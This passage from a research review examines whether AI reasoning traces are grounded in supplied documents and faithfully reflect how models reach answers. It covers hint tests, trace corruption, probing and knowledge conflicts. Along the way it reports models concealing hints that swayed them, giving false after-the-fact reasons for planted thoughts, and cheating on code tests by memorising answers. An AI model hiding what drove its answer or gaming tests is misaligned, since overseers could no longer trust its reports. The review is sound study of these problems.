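### What a score for the whole trace hides

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between answers and traces. They tested small reasoning models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check each answer and each sentence of the trace against the article.

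| Model | Answer grounded | Every sentence grounded | Every key sentence grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.40% | 6.00% | 39.11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.00% | 28.35% | 52.93% |

The 6% is the share of traces in which every sentence is grounded, so longer traces tend to score lower, as longer summaries do when Vectara marks each summary as a whole. If each sentence is grounded with probability *p*, independently of the others, a trace of *n* sentences is fully grounded with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that probability is 77% for five sentences and 8% for fifty.

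The rates per sentence are lower but still concerning. For the 1.5B model, 21.03% of sentences were ungrounded in traces that ended in the right answer, and 40.64% in traces that ended in a wrong one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 8.26% and 19.72%. If 79% of sentences are grounded and errors are independent, only 6% of twelve-sentence traces would be fully grounded. Errors probably cluster, so the actual share would be higher than this estimate.

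Many sentences in a long trace have little to do with the answer, so Nie and colleagues also looked for the key ones. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a model. They removed sentences from the trace one at a time and found the one whose absence made the answer most improbable. Then they looked for the sentence that mattered most to that one, and repeated this step until they reached the article. This gives a single path from the article to the answer.

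Counting only the sentences on this path raised the 1.5B model's score from 6% to 39.11%, mostly because there were fewer sentences to get wrong. In traces with right answers, 19.28% of the key sentences were ungrounded, against 21.03% of all sentences, which is only weak evidence that the model makes fewer errors in key sentences. The 39.11% score is more worrying than the 6% because it means that most traces had errors in key sentences, not just in asides.

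The judge's errors also compound over long traces. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of grounded sentences, a trace of fifty grounded sentences has only an 8% chance of passing. Nie and colleagues' judge received the article and one sentence, without the question or the earlier steps, so a sentence such as "So he must have been the second one" was difficult to check. The judge could label remarks such as "Wait, I need to think" as neutral, and these did not count as errors. The researchers compared a different detector, HHEM-2.1, with human labels on 200 responses. It found 83.25% of the errors, and 86.14% of its flags were right. That comparison doesn't measure how often Qwen3-32B, the judge used for the table, was wrong.

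Model size also made a large difference here. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same DeepSeek model gave grounded answers on NewsQA 87.20% of the time, almost 20 percentage points more than the 1.5B version.

Longer reasoning traces do not necessarily have a higher rate of flawed steps. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 label more than 200,000 steps as either sound or containing something incorrect or unsupported, in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the longest traces, averaging 32 steps, and had the lowest rate of flawed steps, 13.74%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23 steps, and 38.80% of its steps were flawed. The labels combine factual errors with unsupported claims, so these rates are not a pure measure of how closely the steps follow the supplied text.

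Lu and colleagues also labelled whether the reasoning up to each step relied on a bad premise. It did at 27.64% of steps for the DeepSeek model, twice the rate at which steps introduced a new fault, and at 58.96% for Llama. A step can introduce no error of its own and still inherit an earlier one. Definitions that cover only the claims a step introduces, such as Pham and colleagues', miss these inherited errors. In the airport example, the last step repeats that the club is based in Stockholm, and the annotators marked it grounded.

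Nie and colleagues write that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models do, but there is little evidence that improving a model's reasoning generally makes it less reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions that established such a trade-off for any intervention.

### Questions built from the bad steps

Nie and colleagues tried to find out whether an ungrounded step does any harm when the answer is right. They collected NewsQA cases in which the answer was right but the trace contained ungrounded sentences. They gave GPT-5.2 the article, the original question and the trace with those sentences marked, and asked it to write five new questions that the article could answer but that would lead the small model into the same mistake. The small model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the question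 it got wrong most often.

The 1.5B model answered the new questions incorrectly 59.48% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 48.75% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that bad steps reflect real misreadings that happened to do no damage the first time. They use this to argue against training that rewards only the final answer.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.2 was instructed to add distracting details, make the wrong answer look like the obvious choice and require at least two steps to tell the right one apart. Keeping the worst of five questions raised the failure rate further. Small models would presumably fail many questions written this way, whatever reasoning steps they were based on. The experiment doesn't compare these questions with equally tricky ones built from grounded steps, which would be a fairer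 test. The experiment does show that a correct answer to one question about an article is weak evidence that the model understood the article.

### Can models find the bad steps?

Reading 160,000 traces by hand is impractical, so models do most of the checking. Pham and colleagues tested how closely these judges match the human labels. Each judge received the documents, the question, the trace and a list of the four error types for that kind of task. The scores are F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged steps that are ungrounded) and recall *R* (the share of ungrounded steps that the judge flags) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The second column measures whether the judge also named the right type of error.

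| Judge | Finding ungrounded steps | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.46 | 72.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.53 | 58.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.46 | 58.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.59 | 54.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.56 | 27.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark's training set | 71.21 | 61.23 |

An F1 of about 81 means that, if precision and recall are equal, the best judge misses almost one bad step in five and is wrong about almost one flag in five. These traces were chosen for difficulty, so judges would surely do better on an ordinary sample. Newer models have also replaced the ones at the top of the table. The comparison puts Qwen3.5-27B at a slight disadvantage because it was one of the three judges whose disagreements decided what went into the test set, and when they disagreed about whether a step was grounded, at least one of them had to be wrong.

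Removing the error list lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Having the judge label one step at a time made no consistent difference, lowering Gemma's score by 10 points and raising Qwen's by 1. In REVEAL, by contrast, Google's PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged a whole chain at once and 76.4 when the researchers combined its judgments of the separate steps.

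Older judges were noticeably worse at checking logic than at checking facts. The best scores in REVEAL were 88.4 for deciding whether a paragraph supported a step and 77.6 for deciding whether a step followed from the ones before. These judges were therefore weakest on the errors that take the most thought to spot. The best models may no longer have this weakness. In the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the exam questions than on the Wikipedia ones, while GPT-5.4 did worse on the exam questions.

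A judge also has to know which standard to apply. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares grounding, which requires the reference to support every claim, with a version of factuality, under which an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. A true detail that isn't in the reference, like the year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, fails the first standard but passes the second.

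Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 short answers by the second standard, then ran seven model judges on the same answers. Most judges agreed with the people more often, and wrongly failed fewer answers, when the prompt asked about truth rather than support. Using a stronger model did not by itself remove the problem. The study dealt with factual questions, where truth is the right standard. When the task is to check grounding, a judge that checks truth instead would make the opposite error, passing the step "The tower opened in 1889" although the document says 1899. A prompt that asks only whether a step is "a hallucination" does not specify which standard to apply.

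Human labels also contain errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel two established sets of news summaries that people had labelled as supported by the article or not. They then reviewed cases in which the three labels differed. Where both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. Some apparent mistakes by a judge may therefore be annotator errors. However, the reviewers were two of the researchers, and they read the models' explanations before deciding, so they may have found some wrong verdicts persuasive.

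## Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

The trace usually shows only part of how the model reached its answer. Models often change an answer because of a hint but don't mention the hint in their steps. On easy questions, they can write a long deliberation after the final answer is already detectable inside the network. The steps and the answer are more closely connected on questions the model has to work out.

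Reading a trace can't settle whether it is process-faithful, so researchers change something and see what happens to the answer, or look inside the network. Each test supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a suggested answer to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it | The trace omits something that changed the answer | Whether the steps it does contain had any effect |
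| Truncation | Cuts the trace short and asks for the answer | The model could answer without the missing steps | Whether it did the same work internally |
| Corruption | Puts a mistake into a step | The answer depends on the written steps | Whether the steps leave anything out |
| Injection | Writes a foreign step into the trace | Text in the trace can steer the answer | Whether the model's own steps steer it as much |
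| Probing | Predicts the answer from the network's internal state | The answer is detectable before the trace gives it | Whether the model has settled on it |
| Unlearning | Alters the model to weaken its hold on a step's content | The answer relied on that content | What it means if the answer stays the same |

### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted biases in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the example answers or a suggestion from an authority figure. The biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

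Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to exam questions from MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rate modestly before it levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

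Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

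These rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so part of the difference between studies may come from how each study scored acknowledgements.

Young also describes a test in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A document passage that contains the right answer is much more like a helpful hint than a harmful one, so the model may not acknowledge using it.

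### The passage a grounded trace leaves out

A hint is part of the model's input, just as a document is, so a trace can omit the passage that decided the answer even if the input supports every sentence in the trace. Trace B in the tower example omitted the user's guess in this way, and a trace could also omit a decisive passage deep in a long file.

Suppose a prompt contains two bids for a building job and an email in which a manager says she likes the first bidder. The model recommends the first bidder, and its trace cites that firm's lower price and earlier completion date. Without the email, the model recommends the second bidder, and its trace cites that firm's longer guarantee. All of these details are accurately taken from the bids, so checking either trace against the documents would find no factual errors. Only comparing the two runs shows that the email changed the recommendation.

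Hint experiments show that models can behave this way, but most of them use exam questions with no document, so they don't measure how often it happens with contracts or research papers.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the trace while keeping the prompt the same. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences.

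In the truncation test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In the corruption test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

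The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the trace. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Truncation | Corruption | Accuracy gained from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic of short passages) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
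| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. On LogiQA, the set closest to reading a document, the trace influenced the answers considerably but hardly improved them.

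Two further tests checked whether the trace helped in ways its text doesn't show. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found. Having a model reword the trace also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the phrasing carried hidden information. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. A likely reason is that they can answer more of the questions without the steps.

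Tutek and colleagues point out that corrupting a step with a planted mistake may override the reasoning the model would otherwise have used. If so, a changed answer proves that the model follows text it is given, but not that the original step produced the original answer.

### Planting a thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further and inserted into the trace reasons that the model would never have produced. They tested this method, called Thought Injection, on 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

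The researchers inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out. An "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a "plausible" version gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The model then continued the trace as if it had written the sentence itself. Three reasoning models produced 45,000 responses, a third of them without an inserted sentence. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and a model judge decided whether the reply gave the planted reason as the model's own.

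| Model | Item included, no injection | Included, extreme | Reason disclosed, extreme | Included, plausible | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The first finding favours traces, because it shows that their contents can strongly influence the answer. The second is that the explanations models gave afterwards were poor. Asked about Einstein, a model might say it had aimed for a diversity of fields. In this experiment, the real reason was easy to find in the trace, but a model asked for its reason would probably have given a false one.

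The disclosure rates should be read with care because the paper describes the follow-up question in two ways. In one place it is for cases where the item was missing, and in another it comes after every injected response. If the second description is right, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes had to explain an omission it hadn't made. Counting only the lists that did omit the item would then raise its disclosure rate from 35.3% to about 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

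Hao and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-R1 for the most important American presidents and tried one extreme hint in three places. When the hint was in the user's message, the model said that the user had asked it to exclude Lincoln. When the hint was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the trace, the model made up a historical justification. This is mildly encouraging, because people usually put documents in the user's message. But it is a single case, and the system prompt had also told the model that users could not see its thinking without its permission, which may have made it less likely to mention the hint.

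### Reading the answer before the model writes it

As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers which of four options a model would finally choose. They applied the probes at every point in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately. As a third measure, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

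On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative" reasoning, because the reasoning model keeps writing as though the question were still open.

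They measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved over the course of a trace. A gap near 0 means that the answer became apparent in the text about as quickly as it formed inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it differed much less between easy and hard questions.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the first step, and its confidence did not change. On a question about Python 3, however, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and it switched at about the point where the model noted the difference between the versions in its trace.

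The Python case is a reason to be careful with the word "performative". A probe can detect which answer a model is leaning towards, but the model may still change its answer, and text that checks an early guess can be useful even if the model usually keeps that guess. DeepSeek-R1 did usually keep its early guess on MMLU. Stopping it as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

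Moments of apparent doubt, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were more common when the model was internally unsure. They occurred at 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU traces and at 2.0% in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout. This difference of about two to one is too small to support the claim by Boppana and colleagues that such moments appear "almost exclusively" alongside real shifts in belief. The moments also didn't reliably coincide with the shifts.

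Li and colleagues found a similar split with a different technique. They had a small Qwen model judge whether requests for music playlists were safe, inserted flawed steps halfway through its traces, and tracked how its activations changed. The changes lasted for many steps when the answer had depended on the reasoning, but were small and soon faded in easy cases.

### Unlearning a step

All of these tests leave the model's parameters alone. Tutek and colleagues change them. For each step in a trace, they train a copy of the model to find that step less probable, and then ask the copy to answer the question directly, with no trace. They score the result in two ways:

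FF-hard = 1 if unlearning any one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

FF-soft for step i = p(y | M) − p(y | Mᵢ*)

Here y is the original answer, M is the original model, and Mᵢ* is the copy that has unlearned step i. The first score applies to a whole trace. The second identifies the steps that mattered most, based on how much the probability of the original answer falls when each step is unlearned.

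A changed answer would mean little if the training had damaged the model, so the researchers checked each copy on 20 other questions from the same set. On average, about 95% or more of those answers stayed the same, and general exam scores barely changed. The unlearning was only partial because removing a step completely would probably have damaged the model's ability to write. It reduced a step's probability by 21% to 72% on average.

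If the answer changes under these conditions, that is good evidence that it relied on the content of the step. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the method may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the trace may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound. They also asked people to judge the steps, and these people did not find the steps that had the most influence on the model's answer to be plausible explanations.

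This test suits questions that a model answers from memory. It would work less well for questions about a given passage, because a model that has unlearned the date 1899 can still find it in the passage. The natural counterpart for those questions is to edit the passage, sometimes leaving the old trace in place.

### Through the trace or around it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives a single account of what these tests are meant to detect. In faithful reasoning, the prompt (P) influences the answer (A) through the chain of thought (C), P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also influences the answer directly, P → A. A faithful chain of thought has to meet three conditions.

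- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the trace should leave little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so once the trace is known, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so changing the trace should change the answer.

The hint test checks for failures of completeness, and truncation and corruption check for failures of necessity. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the bids example, the recommendation may well depend on the reasons in the trace, but the trace is incomplete because the email still helps predict which bidder the model will choose.

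The three conditions compare the trace with the model, not with the document, so Trace C in the tower example could meet all of them while contradicting the supplied text. The shortcut also doesn't always make the answer wrong. A model that takes a date directly from a contract may well get it right, and the only loss is that the trace doesn't show where the date came from.

Jia and colleagues measure the flow in several ways, including how sensitive the answer is to the words of the prompt and to those of the trace. To check their measures, they took GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer and used models to judge whether the traces acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B's traces did so 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order, but another measure, which blocked the answer's access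 to the trace, reversed it. The check is weak evidence for the sensitivity measures because it compares only two models.

The account also suggests a way to train models. In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. Jia and colleagues then weakened the direct route during training. One version let only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. The model then mentioned the hints much more often in its traces.

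Making an influence visible did not necessarily reduce it. In a code-repair task, models learned to cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests in a table. Three of the four modified training methods made the traces more likely to reveal this, but the cheating continued. A larger model, trained on mathematics without any hints, later followed wrong hints about as often after the modified method as after ordinary training. With the modified method, about 90% of the traces in which it followed a wrong hint mentioned the hint, while such mentions became rarer under ordinary training.

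### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend traces by arguing that the hint test mislabels incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network's computation runs along many paths at once, so any prose description leaves things out. A trace that omits the hint may still report other factors that contributed to the answer.

They first reproduced the earlier finding in three small models, where at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced those traces with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the traces had affected those answers even without mentioning the hint.

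A second experiment separated the two routes that Jia and colleagues describe. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint and c_h the trace written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, along with a trace that was written under the hint's influence but never mentions the hint. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three models on all three datasets. The steps therefore carried some of the hint's influence and were not just a justification added afterwards.

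This is a point in favour of traces, but a limited one. In the bids example, it would mean that the email led the model to list the first bidder's merits, and that the list then helped decide the recommendation. The stated reasons would be causes of the recommendation, but the reader would still not know why the model listed them.

Their other argument is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question and found that, for one model, the chance of at least one mentioning the professor rose to nearly 90% within 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but had left it out. But even an occasional mention becomes likely to appear at least once over enough attempts. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces have an 81% chance of including a mention. The judge that detected mentions was also unreliable, with a precision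 of 36% and a recall of 31% against human labels. The small models almost never mentioned hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, however many traces they wrote.

A better argument for trusting traces is that when a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that supports this argument, which also fits the results on algebra and GPQA. In the contract example, the running totals for late payments probably reflect how the model got its answer, but any steps written before it copies out the start date could contribute little to that answer.

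A trace can also be useful evidence without being complete. Young attributes this view to Baker and colleagues (2025), who argue that traces can help detect bad behaviour even if they don't mirror the internal computation. For example, finding a misread clause in a trace is useful even if the trace omits other things.

Barez and colleagues are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, they accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, but argue that nobody should rely on them alone. They call for additional verification and for causal tests that connect explanations to the model's internals. Zaman and Srivastava also support such checks and don't claim that all traces are faithful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how much an omission counts against a trace. An omission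 matters a great deal to someone who needs to know which passage decided the answer, because the missing passage is the one they are looking for.

### Steps that look important

Even if a trace contains the decisive step, a reader may not be able to pick it out. Du and colleagues measured the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original answer if it continues from s, the trace so far. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model adds step a. The researchers estimated both by having the model finish the trace 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

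In one geometry problem, the model considered the possibility of an error in two steps that read as almost equally important. In the first, it suspected the problem setup in general, which changed nothing. In the second, it suspected the coordinates of point A, which did contain a wrong sign, and this step raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps for a small Qwen model with its thinking mode off. Responses to harder problems were more likely to contain at least one consequential step, which again fits the idea that reasoning matters most when the model needs it.

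The researchers also ran a version of the hint test on moral judgements about people's behaviour. With thinking on, 58% of ordinary responses had at least one consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt suggested an answer. The suggestion had apparently settled most answers before the reasoning began. A trace may therefore mention the hint but contain no consequential step, and it would still be classed as faithful under the usual hint test.

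Du and colleagues then asked whether other models could identify the consequential steps by reading the trace. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models fine-tuned for the task reached roughly half that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces that ended in a right one.

A step can have low advantage and still be necessary. If a model would reliably copy the notice period from a contract at some point in its reasoning, any one sentence that copies it adds almost nothing to the probability of the answer, even though the rest of the reasoning depends on it. Truncation tests what the model would answer immediately, while advantage measures how a step affects the answer the model would give after finishing its reasoning, so the two can give different results for the same step. Also,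 most of these results come from small models working on mathematics.

### Measures that pick out different cases

The same traces often pass one test and fail another. Zaman and Srivastava found that, among traces that failed the hint test, those from Gemma 3 4B did relatively well when they were replaced with dots and relatively badly on the unlearning test. Those from Llama 3.2 3B did well on unlearning, which identified at least one step that mattered in half or more of the traces where the test could be applied.

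Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to do better on one measure would improve its scores on the others. They used three models and two datasets, LogiQA and a version of OpenBookQA that supplies a relevant science fact with each question. Training on the unlearning measure improved scores on the tests that alter the trace in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on those tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. The two kinds of measure are evidently related, although the gains were small. The largest average gain in the unlearning score from training on another measure was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

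The tests that alter the trace did not always agree. Training a model to respond to planted mistakes made it less stable under harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases. This makes some sense, because a model scores well on the first test by changing its answer when the trace changes, and on the second by keeping its answer the same.

Very few of the examples that improved most on the unlearning measure were also among those that improved most on the other measures. When the trace-altering scores rose, it was mainly because the reasoning agreed better with the answer. Among the examples whose unlearning score rose, some traces referred more explicitly to the supplied fact, while others showed little visible change.

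## When the text, the trace and the model's memory disagree, which does the answer follow?

The answer can follow any of the three, and how a program assembles the prompt often determines which. In tests from 2026, leading commercial models almost always accepted a false document when it was the only source in the prompt. When smaller models continued from an out-of-date trace, they mostly repeated its conclusion, but they followed the current document far more often when the same trace was included in a new request. One training method made small models more accurate and also more likely to keep an answer after the document had changed.

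### Editing the document

Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds: the supplied text contradicts the model's memory, one piece of supplied text contradicts another, or the model's memory is inconsistent, so the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. A trace is another source of conflict, because it may contain a conclusion that the current document contradicts.

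If a text gives the true date of the Eiffel Tower, 1889, a model will answer that 11 years passed before the 1900 exhibition whether it takes the date from the text or from memory. Correct answers of this kind can't show which source the model used, however many are collected. The text has to be edited to tell the two apart. If the date is changed to 1899, a model that uses the text will answer one year instead of 11.

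Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this kind of edit. Their software takes a question, its answer and a passage, and replaces every mention of the answer with another name, date, number, organisation or place. In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

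M_R = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and pₛ is how often it gives the substitute. Google's T5, fine-tuned on a set of search questions, usually gave the substitute no more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version fine-tuned on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, and the ratio excludes these. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

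These figures come from old models and slightly clumsy passages. Human graders found the edited wording grammatical in 84% of a sample, compared with 98% for the originals. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that this clumsiness partly explains why models in early studies tended to stick to their memorized answers, while models in a later study with fluent false passages tended to follow the text. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata inferred it by comparing studies and did not test it.

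*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests models with documents that lack the answer, sets of documents that disagree, and counterfactual documents. *aiXamine* (2025), a larger suite that includes the benchmark, reports that *FaithEval* has 4,992 question-and-context pairs. Under the scoring *aiXamine* describes, a faithful model should reply "unknown" when the answer is missing, report a conflict when the documents disagree, and accept the false premise when they are counterfactual. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models did especially badly on the counterfactual documents, often reverting to common knowledge. It also points out that developers mostly train models to be right about the world, so the test requires something close to the opposite.

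*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* applies the same paired design to missing evidence. Each question comes with two versions of a text, one that contains the answer and one minimally changed to remove it.

### More accurate and less responsive

Xu and colleagues used counterfactual documents to test how training affects a model's use of evidence. Their main dataset, QASPER, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on language processing. An edit might change a reported result from 4.2 points to 2.4. The researchers reviewed the test pairs by hand, and software scored the answers.

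They report three main quantities:

- **Original accuracy** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly from the original document.
- **Counterfactual accuracy** is the share for which it gives the new answer from the edited document.
- **Bypass** is the share of originally correct answers that the model repeats after the edit.

The training method was on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student writes a response, and at every token the teacher, given the same question and document, supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets guidance on text it produces itself, including its mistakes, whereas in simpler forms of distillation it imitates responses that the teacher wrote. In the main experiment, both models were from the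 Qwen3 family, and the student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Abstains when evidence is deleted | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's traces that end correctly | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
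| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

Original accuracy rises from the first row to the fourth, while every other measure gets worse. Someone who tested only with unedited papers would pick on-policy distillation as the best of the four.

Xu and colleagues summarise the split as an interaction, the change on edited documents minus the change on original ones:

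(39.2 − 44.5) − (52.4 − 49.0) = −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 points

The interaction would be zero if training had changed both accuracies by the same amount. The 95% confidence interval runs from −12.4 to −5.1. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions taken from peer reviews, original accuracy rose by 2.1 points and counterfactual accuracy fell by 2.6, for an interaction of −4.7.

Each model's bypass rate covers only the questions that model first got right. Multiplying the rate by the model's original accuracy converts it to a share of all questions. Before training, the student repeated its original correct answer on about 10% of all questions (0.201 × 0.490), even though the edit had made that answer wrong. After training, it did so on about 19% (0.358 × 0.524).

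When the researchers reworded the decisive passage without changing its meaning, training raised accuracy almost as much as it did on the originals. Most of the gain also remained when they inserted irrelevant paragraphs. Training hurt performance when they changed or deleted the decisive evidence. This pattern helps rule out the possibility that training simply made the student fragile. Even the untrained student correctly abstained only 22.0% of the time after a deletion, so training worsened an already poor result.

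### What the student already believed

Before training, the researchers measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it was given no document, and sorted the questions into four equal groups by the strength of that preference. These are the bypass rates for each group.

| Prior preference for the original answer | Before training | After on-policy distillation | With paired documents |
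|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| Second | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Third | 21% | 34% | 25% |
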